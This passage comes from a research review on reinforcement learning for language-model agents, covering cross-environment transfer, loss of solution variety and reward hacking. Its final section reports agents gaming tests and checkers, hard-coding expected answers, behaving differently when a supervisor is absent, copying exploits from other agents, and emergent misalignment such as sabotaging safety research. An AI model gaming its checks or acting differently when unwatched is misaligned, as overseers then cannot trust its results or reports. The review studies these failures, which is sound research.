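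With only four environments, many other properties could also explain the results. One is how much the agent learned, since the agent that improved most in its own environment also lost most elsewhere. To check this, the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long. Its gain on Sokoban reached 68 points, more than the ALFWorld agent's gain on ALFWorld, but its average loss elsewhere was still only 4.7 points. The amount learned therefore doesn't fully explain the losses in other environments.

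State randomization is a better test because it changes one property and leaves the task alone. It adds irrelevant text to what the agent sees in half of the training attempts, such as a remark that the wall is blue or that a monitor is showing a shopping page. Across both checkpoints, it raised success in 11 of 15 comparisons on unseen environments, with an average gain of about 3 points over all 15. The largest gain was for an agent trained on Sokoban from the first checkpoint, which solved 24.8% of WebShop tasks when trained with the extra text and 15.0% when trained without it, compared with 34.4% before RL. The extra text mostly reduced the losses caused by RL, since only one agent trained with it did better in an unseen environment than before RL. That agent trained on WebShop from the second checkpoint, and its ALFWorld score rose from 21.9% to 25.8%.

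Explicit reasoning made a larger difference in some cases. After RL on ALFWorld from the second checkpoint, an agent that reasoned before acting solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks, while one that wrote only actions solved 1.0%. After training on Sokoban, the agent without reasoning had improved more on Sokoban itself (60.7 points against 35.7) but scored lower on ALFWorld (9.2% against 20.0%). Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning keeps an agent from relying on shallow habits that work in only one environment. However, they removed reasoning in both training and testing, so some of the difference may come from how much it helps to think before acting in an unfamiliar environment.

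The two checkpoints also show that SFT before RL reduced the drop in success on WebShop, which was in the SFT data, but led to a drop on Sokoban, which wasn't. After RL on Sokoban, success on WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without SFT, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. After RL on WebShop, success on Sokoban barely changed without SFT (12.5% to 12.8%), but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it.

According to Liu and colleagues, SFT consolidates knowledge of the environments it covers and risks erasing knowledge of others. But the checkpoint with SFT started RL with a slightly higher Sokoban score than the one without, so SFT had not erased the ability. It seems instead to have made the ability more likely to degrade during the RL that followed. The reason is unclear, but SFT may make the behaviour in its data harder to change, so that later training changes other behaviour more.

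The SFT data for WebShop and ALFWorld came from the model's own attempts, including failures. SPA's first stage also uses unfiltered attempts, so this result gives some support to having an agent learn how an environment works before training it on the reward. It also suggests that preparing an agent for one environment may make its other abilities easier to lose.

### RL, the environments, or too few tasks?

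The training environment clearly matters. With the same model and algorithm, training on ALFWorld reduced performance in other environments three times as much as training on SciWorld, and adding irrelevant text to the observations was enough to change the result. It is less clear whether RL itself causes the harm, because neither study included an agent trained by SFT alone, and any training on few tasks might have the same effect. SPA's agent, which first learned to predict Sokoban, did no better on FrozenLake either.

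Scores in unseen environments also moved in different directions across the studies, mostly rising for Xi and colleagues and mostly falling for Liu and colleagues. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues' checkpoints had already trained on some of the test environments, so RL could make them forget that recent training. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because the first checkpoint's score also fell on ALFWorld, which it had not trained on. The two teams also used different base models.

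*Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison of SFT and RL in Minecraft. Its RL training used a pass-or-fail reward with a small length penalty and covered only 30 tasks, while testing covered more than 800. One type of agent, which issues movement commands, averaged 10.6% over the full test set after SFT and 39.1% on unseen tasks after RL. The two agents may also have had different supervised training, so RL may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL on few tasks always produces skills limited to those tasks.

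Their main agent, CrossHA, can also choose among several kinds of action. It succeeded in 68.8% of attempts at its training tasks and 49.1% of attempts at unseen ones. That gap could reflect overfitting, or the unseen tasks could be harder. Scores on both sets from before RL would separate the two explanations. All the tasks also took place in Minecraft, so the result is closer to transfer from easy to hard WebShop tasks than to transfer from BabyAI to WebShop.

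A decisive experiment would train three copies of one model in the same environment: one with RL, one with SFT on expert demonstrations, and one with SFT on its own successful attempts, refreshed as it improves. Researchers would compare the copies in unseen environments when each had reached the same score in the training environment. If performance in the unseen environments fell equally for all three, narrow training would be the likely cause. If it fell more only for the copy trained on expert demonstrations, the problem would be imitating another agent's behaviour. If it fell more for the RL copy than for the third, the likely cause would be how RL uses the reward, including its penalties for failed attempts. Earlier work on single-turn tasks, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that RL preserved more general ability than SFT did.

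Repeating the experiment with 1, 10 and 100 environments, while keeping the total number of attempts the same, would test the breadth view directly. If the view is right, the RL agent should lose less performance elsewhere as the number of environments grows, with no change to the reward.

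## Does training on reward narrow what an agent can do?

An agent can lose solutions even in the environment where it trains. In the SPA experiments, plain RL lowered Pass@8 on FrozenLake for all four models. The debate over this narrowing began with mathematics problems, which a model answers in a single turn, and experiments on agents have since produced evidence for both sides.

### The argument from mathematics

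Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after RL on mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained "base" models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

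Yue and colleagues think that RL mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the model loses some rare solutions in the process. In one of their runs, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 kept falling.

With hundreds of attempts, a model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. To rule this out, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level word problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The six RL algorithms they tried, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. RL also makes a model's output less random, but the gap remained when they raised the trained model's sampling temperature to match the base model's randomness. Training on solutions from a stronger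 model, by contrast, raised success at every number of attempts.

A loss of variety on one problem can spread to others. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), models trained with RL ended up solving fewer of their training questions than the base models did with the same number of samples. Their answers had become less varied even on questions they had never solved, where they most needed to try different answers.

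All of these tasks are single-turn. Yue and colleagues suggest that interacting with an environment over many turns might give a model the new experience it lacks.

### Problems gained and problems lost

Pass@k is averaged over problems, so it can fall even when a model learns to solve new ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through the same problems. Early in training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

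They blame the time that RL spends on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, then

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \frac{d\,\text{Pass@}k}{dp} = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k = 256$, the derivative of Pass@k with respect to $p$ is 256 when $p$ is 0 and almost zero when $p$ is 1/8. Once a problem yields one success in eight attempts, more training on it can usually do little to raise Pass@256, but it still makes the model favour the solutions it already samples most. There are exceptions, because a problem with a $p$ of 1% produces a success in eight attempts about 8% of the time, and its Pass@256 of 92% leaves some room for improvement.

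Between the fifth and the twentieth training pass, Pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. GRPO would provide no learning signal on such problems, but here a wrong answer scores −1, and an update that uses this score directly can push the model away from its failed attempts. RL can therefore teach a model new solutions even while the average falls, but the ordinary method narrows the model if it runs for long enough.

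Outside researchers can't easily tell what RL adds to a commercial or open model because they don't know exactly what was in its pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if the intermediate steps were correct too. On problems within that range, RL raised Pass@1 but never Pass@128. When they ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, Pass@128 rose by up to 42 points on those and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or much too hard.

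In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used puzzles in which a model shortens a string of symbols one step at a time. The harder puzzles needed more steps than the output limit allowed, so the model could solve them only by merging several steps into one valid shortcut. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the base model solved 17.5% of 80 puzzles and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, the model could reliably solve such puzzles within 16 attempts.

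Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts worked faster at first but then levelled off, because the model copied every step of a successful attempt, including invalid ones that happened to do no harm. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same puzzle, so it discouraged steps that were more common in failures. Similarly, in a further experiment on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B trained with RL found solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

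### The Echo Trap

The best-known warning about narrowing in agents comes from *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They used PPO and GRPO to train 0.5-billion-parameter models on Sokoban, FrozenLake and a one-turn gambling task called Bandit, and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop. In Bandit, the agent chooses between two options named after professions, one of which is riskier but has a higher average reward. Early in training, the agent reasoned in various ways about what the names might imply, but later it repeated nearly the same phrases every time. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap, in which training keeps reinforcing a pattern of reasoning that once earned a reward, and the agent's performance eventually breaks down.

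They looked for signs that appear before the breakdown. One was the standard deviation of the rewards, which shows whether the agent's attempts still have different outcomes. Another was the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly an update changes the model's weights. The table shows the training steps at which these changed under PPO.

| Environment | Reward variation falls | Mean reward | Gradient spikes |
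|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 40 | collapses at 90 | 90 |
| Bandit | lowest around 70 | peaks at 120 | 170 |
| Sokoban | around 10 | falls around 10 | 110 |

Falling reward variation gave 50 steps of warning before collapse on FrozenLake but no warning on Sokoban. The signal is also ambiguous, because rewards of 1 and 0 vary less when an agent becomes reliable. Their standard deviation falls from 0.5 at a 50% success rate to 0.22 at 95%, so a developer who watched only this number could mistake improvement for the start of a collapse.

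Wang and colleagues then trained the agent only on the starting positions where its rewards varied most. This extends DAPO's rule of discarding groups with identical rewards to groups with nearly identical rewards. On FrozenLake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of positions delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it for the rest of the run. The filtering helped less with GRPO.

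In the Echo Trap, the agents' ordinary success rate falls, whereas the models that Yue and colleagues trained kept improving at Pass@1 while Pass@256 fell. *RAGEN* tracked success, the randomness of the output and the length of the reasoning, but not Pass@k, so it cannot show whether the agents had lost rare solutions before their success rate fell. A simpler possibility is that training became unstable and damaged all of the agents' abilities at once.

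The model trained on WebShop did not collapse under either algorithm. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its existing knowledge of language and its high initial reward. But it was also six times as large as the other models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of existing knowledge from that of size.

### Reasoning that ignores the task

An agent's reasoning can stay varied and still become useless. Imagine a Sokoban agent that writes "I should get behind the box and push it towards the target" in a dozen different wordings, whatever the board looks like. Its output looks healthy by the usual measure, entropy, which is high when the text is hard to predict. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

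$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies for a single input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it. In template collapse, the conditional entropy stays high while the mutual information falls towards zero.

Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues use a matching test. They take reasoning that the agent wrote for one board and compute the probability the model assigns to that text after each board in the batch. The match succeeds if the text is most probable after its own board. With 64 boards, reasoning that ignores the board would match by chance 1.56% of the time. A second version of the test measures how much more probable the text is after its own board than after an average one. Neither version needs another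 model.

In their runs, this measure fell before the success rate did. Across runs with different settings, its correlation with success reached +0.39, while entropy's was between −0.11 and −0.14. This makes it a better monitor than entropy, but it still leaves most of the differences in success unexplained.

*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to a poor ratio of signal to noise. Part of each update comes from the reward and depends on how the attempts at a task differed. Another part comes from two common additions to the loss, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a bonus for random output. These additions act on every task with about the same force. For the reward part $g_{\text{task}}$, Wang and colleagues derive a limit of the form

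$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid X=x)}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $C$ is a constant. If all attempts at a board earn nearly the same reward, the reward part is tiny and the additions dominate. They encourage fluent and varied text but have nothing to do with the particular board. The formula leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences. Even so, when Wang and colleagues measured the gradients, the reward part grew with the variance under both of the algorithms they examined.

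To test the explanation, they trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the boards, ranked at every step by reward variance.

| Boards used | Reward variance | Success (%) | Mutual-information score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1 | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0 | 0.73 | 1.87 |

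The last row has the pattern of template collapse, with fairly high entropy and the lowest dependence on the input. However, the bottom two quarters consist of groups with almost no variation in reward, so those agents had little to learn from in any case. The experiment shows that reward variance matters, but it does not show that the terms added to the loss make the agent ignore the board. If they did, weakening them should make the agent attend to the board again, yet when Wang and colleagues varied the strength of these terms, entropy changed much more than mutual information did.

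Training only on the boards with varied rewards often helped. With a 3-billion-parameter model and PPO, it raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and on FrozenLake from 67.0% to 77.9%. With GRPO on FrozenLake, however, it lowered success from 70.9% to 67.9%. The benefit also disappeared when 80% or more of the environment's behaviour was random, because rewards then varied for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices.

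In another Sokoban experiment, Wang and colleagues kept every board but used only the best and worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. An agent can therefore succeed more often even as its reasoning becomes more generic, perhaps because its moves no longer depend much on the reasoning it writes before them.

### Counting attempts and searches

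Neither *RAGEN* study measured how many tasks an agent could solve given many attempts. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured this with PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may use at most $T$ rounds of interaction. They compute it with the usual Pass@k formula, separately for each $T$. The limit on rounds matters because some tasks need several rounds however often the agent tries. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent normally has to look up the film before it can look up the director.

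Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search ten paragraphs per question, two of them relevant. The training set had 200 questions. Half were comparison questions, where the agent can look up the two items in either order, and half were two-step questions like the one about the director. Zhai and colleagues trained one copy of the model with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers, and another with SFT on one expert trajectory per question. They then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 new questions of each type, with up to five searches per attempt. As a check, they also tested the models on 100 mathematics problems without search. The table shows how many each model solved at least once.

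| Questions | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two-step | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do on two-step questions, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. The RL model solved five two-step questions that the base model never solved, and lost one that the base model had solved. If RL had no effect, each of the six would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time (two-sided sign test), so chance could easily explain the gain. Adding the comparison questions, where RL also gained five and lost one, lowers the probability to about 4%, but Zhai and colleagues did not plan that combined test in advance.

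Luck also affects which questions count as solvable. A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time has only a 47% chance of getting it right at least once in 64 attempts. Repeating the attempts with the base model would therefore add some questions to its list of solvable questions and remove others.

The RL model's lead over the SFT model is more certain. The RL model solved nine two-step questions that the SFT model did not, and the reverse happened once. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The SFT model's own decline from 77 to 73 is less certain, since it lost seven questions and gained three, a split that would occur by chance about 34% of the time.

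Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference between RL and SFT to the agent's own exploration, because both methods used the same 200 questions. But the RL model learned from 16,000 of its own attempts over 55 hours, while the SFT model saw 200 demonstrations three times in about 12 minutes. The demonstrations also followed a fixed template, with searches for the exact title of each relevant paragraph. An SFT model trained on its own successful attempts would be a fairer comparison.

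Two results weaken the claim that RL taught the agent to combine searches. First, without any searches, the RL model could answer 9 of the two-step questions within 64 attempts, compared with 3 for the base model. That gain of six is larger than the gain of four with five searches, so RL may have partly taught the agent to commit to a short answer in the form the checker accepts. Second, 150 steps before training ended, the RL model solved only 78 two-step questions, one more than the base model.

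This run also did not show the usual pattern, in which a model becomes more reliable but loses rare solutions. On two-step questions, the RL model's Pass@1 was 33.5%, slightly below the base model's 36.3%, and it did better than the base model only with about four or more attempts. Because training did not raise Pass@1 on these questions, the run is a weak test of whether raising Pass@1 makes an agent lose its rarer solutions.

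The variety of the searches is more direct evidence against narrowing. In 64 attempts at a two-step question, the base model used about 40 different search sequences on average, the RL model 45 and the SFT model 15. In this experiment, imitating a template narrowed the agent's behaviour, but training on reward did not.

### Why many turns might make a difference

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* measured the same two limits in four environments, including FrozenLake and a multi-turn programming task. The RL agents' advantage over their base models on Pass@k shrank, and sometimes reversed, with only a few turns per attempt.

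The programming task and FrozenLake also allowed a comparison of single actions. Starting from the same situation, the RL agent chose the better action in 46.8% of cases in programming and 42.8% on FrozenLake. These figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7% after a deliberately inserted mistake. After such a mistake on FrozenLake, the RL agent succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the base model.

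Better recovery from mistakes can greatly raise Pass@k because success depends on getting through many turns in a row. Suppose a task takes ten turns, and an agent has a 60% chance of getting through each one without going irretrievably wrong. An attempt succeeds 0.6% of the time, so 64 attempts include a success about 32% of the time. If better recovery raises the chance per turn to 80%, an attempt succeeds 11% of the time, and 64 attempts almost always include a success. The agent can now solve tasks on which all 64 attempts would previously have failed, even though it has learned no action that was previously impossible.

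A language model assigns some probability to almost any sequence of words, so with unlimited attempts the base model could produce nearly any solution. Whether RL counts as adding a new ability or making an existing one appear more often therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets.

### Familiarity, length, size or k?

A model's familiarity with a task might explain when narrowing occurs, but researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. SPA's developers found narrowing in unfamiliar grid games but none in WebShop and ALFWorld. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for single-turn tasks. A 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its RL version at 64 attempts on AIME, a mathematics competition, but the RL version stayed ahead on logic puzzles, which were probably rarer in pretraining.

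In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, RL expanded ability only on tasks that were neither routine nor almost impossible, which may help reconcile these results. Mathematics may leave little room for improvement at large $k$, while a small model that can't read a FrozenLake grid may have too little skill to build on. RL also failed to carry skills into a new type of story problem when that type made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but succeeded when it made up 1%. Familiarity explains missing gains better than losses, though, because Pass@128 on familiar problems stayed level in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues but fell in those by Yue and colleagues.

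The length of training helps to explain the losses. Over the 20 passes in the overtraining study, problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3% of the training weight, and the later passes mostly lowered Pass@256. SPA's Pass@k also rose at first and fell later. But longer training isn't always harmful. In the symbol puzzles, valid shortcuts became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 iterations, because many of the puzzles could not be solved without shortcuts. The effect of longer training seems to depend on whether the agent still has unsolved tasks that it could learn to solve. Long runs can also fail for other reasons. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that continuing one run caused a sudden drop in programming scores, and that the developers had to reset the optimiser and the reference model before training further.

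Model size explains less of the narrowing. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter RL model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested, while the 7-billion-parameter RL model did not. But the base model that overtook its RL version on Minerva also had 32 billion parameters. Among SPA's models, narrowing on Sokoban did not follow size either.

The number of attempts, $k$, can decide which model looks better, but it doesn't explain all the differences between results. In mathematics, RL models usually fall behind only after tens or hundreds of attempts. On FrozenLake, SPA's developers saw a decline at eight attempts, while in Zhai and colleagues' experiment the RL model was behind at one attempt and ahead at 64. Sampling temperature also matters because raising it recovers some of the lost variety, but Zhai and colleagues tested only one temperature.

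An experiment could separate these explanations by using a grid game that no model has seen. Researchers would take models of three sizes from one family and train copies of each on no text, a little text or a lot of text from the game. They would then run the same long RL training on every copy, with several random seeds, and save the model at regular intervals. Each saved model would make 1,024 attempts at each of the same 300 boards, at two temperatures, so that the researchers could compute Pass@k for every $k$ up to 1,024. They would count the boards that became solvable after RL separately from those that stopped being solvable, and sample each base model twice to measure how many boards change by chance.

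If familiarity is the main cause, copies that saw little of the game should lose boards, while copies of the same size that saw more of it should gain them. If overtraining is the cause, all copies should first gain boards, then lose them once they have mastered most of the training boards. If the losses appear at $k = 8$ but mostly vanish at 1,024 attempts or at the higher temperature, the agents can still produce their old solutions but are less likely to.

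## Do agents learn the flaws in their reward?

An agent can keep its old solutions, gain new ones and still not do what its developer wanted, because the reward is flawed. In the first version of the SPA paper, Chen and colleagues suggested that learning the environment first helps with this problem too, since the agent builds a world model "rather than overfitting reward quirks". Their experiments can't test this, because success in Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku means solving the puzzle, so the reward has no obvious flaw to exploit. The evidence on exploiting flawed rewards, which most researchers call reward hacking, comes from other environments, mainly programming tasks with faulty checks.

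### How a shortcut takes over

Suppose an agent has to write a function that counts the working days between two dates, and three tests check it. In one attempt, the agent writes a function that works for any dates. In another, it stores the three expected answers and returns them. Both attempts score 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. In a third attempt, the agent's function mishandles only one public holiday, but it fails a test and gets the same negative advantage as an attempt in which the agent wrote nothing. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out, training reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, just as it would a real solution.

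The shortcut can take over even if the agent rarely tries it at first. Say the agent picks approach $a$ with probability $\pi_a$, the approach earns an average reward of $r_a$, and the average over all approaches is $\bar r$. In the basic form of RL, the update changes the agent's preference for the approach in proportion to

$$\pi_a\,(r_a - \bar r)$$

An agent might store the answers in 2% of its attempts, which always works, and write a real function in the other 98%, which works 20% of the time. Its average reward is then 0.216. Its preference for storing answers rises by 0.02 × (1 − 0.216), or about 0.016, and its preference for writing a real function falls by the same amount. The agent can learn the shortcut this way without intending to cheat, but only if it sometimes tries it.

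A theorem that Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022, and that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, shows how hard it is to rule out such conflicts. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the developer's scoring $R$, and $J_{R^*}(\pi)$ its expected total under the reward the developer really wanted. The scoring is hackable if there are two policies for which

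$$J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi) < J_{R^*}(\pi')$$

When training can adjust the agent's probabilities continuously, there is a policy change that raises the score while lowering the intended reward, unless the score ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does or one of the two is the same for every policy. The theorem does not show that training will find such a change.

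### Exploits learned during training

The best-known study is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. Models that learned to exploit coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, because outsiders don't have Anthropic's models or environments. The models trained on programming problems whose checker had three known flaws. In one version, the prompt described the flaws and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them anyway under most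 training settings. In another version, the prompt didn't mention the flaws, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described them. Both Olmo models then learned to use the flaws, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The spread to other behaviour was less consistent. In the version with documents, the most misaligned Olmo run misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests, but one test accounted for most of this. In that test, the model fabricated a compliance violation by a human colleague to expand its own role 65% of the time. Its rate on the other tests was at most 5.5%. The same model also became slightly more misaligned when it trained with the flaws removed.

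Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave it hints about exploits. Misalignment rose only in the runs that learned to exploit the tests, as their exploitation rate climbed to about 100%. A training prompt that described exploitation as acceptable largely prevented the wider misalignment, although the model still exploited the tests. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

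In a third study, exploitation spread from one agent to another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models with GRPO on difficult programming problems. They based the reward on a flawed checker and used a stricter one to test which solutions worked. All four models learned to exploit the flawed checker. When the researchers showed examples of one model's submissions to other agents that had not had this training, some copied the exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 51.5% of its submissions after seeing three examples and 84.9% after ten, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%.

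These experiments gave agents an unusually strong incentive to exploit flaws in the reward. Honest work earned almost no reward in Jose and Stastny's experiment because the tests were incorrect, and the other two teams removed easy problems. The results show that RL readily reinforces an exploit when little else earns a reward. They are weaker evidence about agents that can often solve their tasks honestly.

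The programming studies mostly concern writing code, but in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained agents that act over many turns in small grid worlds. These worlds measure both the agent's reward and a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In Boat Race, the agent should circle a track, and it earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square, but the agent loses points for taking it only when a supervisor is present. The table shows approximate results after GRPO training of Qwen2.5 models.

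| Environment | Model size | Reward received | Intended performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 7B and 14B | 22 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 7B (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14B | 40 | 25 |

The Boat Race agents stepped back and forth over one arrow. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, since the agents never tried a full lap. But their tests of a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, suggest that the reward also barely favours laps over stepping back and forth. Without any training on the game, the model completed laps and scored 48 for intended performance, but it received a reward of only 24. Even an agent that tried both behaviours would therefore gain little extra reward from laps.

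Çağatan and Zhao also tried GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, but it did not help in Absent Supervisor. More precise credit assignment can't correct a flawed reward, because it still relies on that reward.

They conclude that RL created the gap between reward and intended performance because the untrained Qwen2.5 models had no such gap. However, those models scored near the minimum on both measures, so they could hardly exploit the reward. The prompts also never stated the goal, so the experiment tests both whether agents can infer the intended task and whether they exploit the reward.

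### Exploits seen only in evaluation

Test exploitation by a finished model is weaker evidence about RL, because the behaviour could come from any stage of training. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models office-style computing tasks that they could solve honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. Exploitation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

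DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, but its later training relied mainly on SFT rather than RL, and it exploited the tasks only 0.6% of the time. This suggests that RL encourages exploitation, but the two models' post-training also differed in other ways. Some models with exploit rates near zero had higher rates on harder versions of the tasks. This fits the arithmetic above, since shortcuts become relatively more rewarding when honest attempts usually fail.

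Good behaviour in an evaluation can be just as hard to interpret. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, a safe agent does not avoid a square that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the square for an item to collect and moved straight onto it.

### Would a world model make exploitation less likely?

SPA ends with PPO on the task reward, so learning the environment first does not remove any flaws in that reward. No published study appears to have measured reward exploitation with and without a world-model stage, so arguments about whether this stage affects exploitation rest on indirect evidence.

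In the working-days example, the effect could go either way. If understanding the environment better raised the agent's honest success rate from 20% to 80%, the first push towards storing answers would fall from 0.016 to 0.004, so the shortcut would still spread, but more slowly. If the agent instead learned more about how the tests work and tried the shortcut in 10% of attempts, with honest success still at 20%, the push would rise to 0.072.

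Çağatan and Zhao's environments also suggest that the effect depends on the problem:

- In Island Navigation, where the agent must reach a goal without entering the water, most of the trained models headed for the water because they mistook it for the goal. An agent that could predict what happens in the water would have less reason to do this.
- In Boat Race, the agent could predict every move perfectly and still have little reason to complete laps.
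- In Absent Supervisor, an agent that understood when the penalty applies would have more reason to take the shortcut while the supervisor was away.

A world model should therefore help with mistakes about the environment, but there is no general reason to expect it to help with flaws in the reward.

The closest experimental evidence comes from the models trained on documents before RL. Jose and Stastny's documents described exploitation approvingly, and models trained on them learned to exploit the tests faster and more reliably. The comparison models also had hints about the exploits in their prompts, so the approving tone may explain much of the difference. Hu and colleagues' documents called exploitation misaligned, but all four models still learned it. Hu and colleagues also tested agents that had only the documents or only the RL, and other agents almost never copied exploits from either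 kind. This suggests that knowledge and reward worked together, but the test measured how often other agents copied exploits, not how often the source agents exploited the checker themselves.

Reading about a checker's flaws differs from learning to predict terminal output, because a world model would learn about the checker only if the agent's practice attempts happened to involve it. Still, these experiments show that an agent that knows more about its environment may not use that knowledge as its developer intended.

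SPA's supervised stage carries another risk because it also trains the model on its own unfiltered attempts. If a few of those attempts contained exploits, the model would learn to repeat them before RL began. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), even a very small amount of exploit data in SFT made otherwise robust models prone to exploiting the reward in later RL. Training only on the environment's responses would keep the model from copying exploits directly, but it would still learn to predict their results.

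The risk grows if the agent trains inside a simulated environment, which SPA does not do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, across a broad range of policies, an inaccurate world model almost always ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the reward is correct. An agent that improves in the simulation may therefore get worse in reality. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a language model played the customer during training. When this customer's replies varied little, the agent earned higher rewards but did worse when other models played the customer. Making the simulated customer more varied reduced the problem.

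Çağatan and Zhao's environments would suit a direct test because they record intended performance separately from reward. Researchers could put half of the agents through SPA's prediction stage, give all of them the same RL training, and compare reward with intended performance in each group.

### Step rewards and other defences

A learned step reward gives the agent a second score to exploit. The model that produces it is trained on past attempts, and RL then pushes the agent towards actions that the model scores too highly. For example, a step scorer trained on attempts in which successful agents often reran their tests might give 0.05 points for each rerun. If the developer adds these points to the outcome reward, an agent that reruns the tests 30 times and fails the task gets 1.5 points, more than the 1 point for a success without reruns.

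A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, concludes that step scores often help when a model chooses among finished answers, but that their advantage is less clear in online RL. Outcome rewards can work better there, partly because step scores are noisier and models may exploit them severely. Agents can also exploit rewards for prediction. VAGEN's agents learned to write vague descriptions that satisfied the judge, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) added fixed rules to its reward to counter similar gaming.

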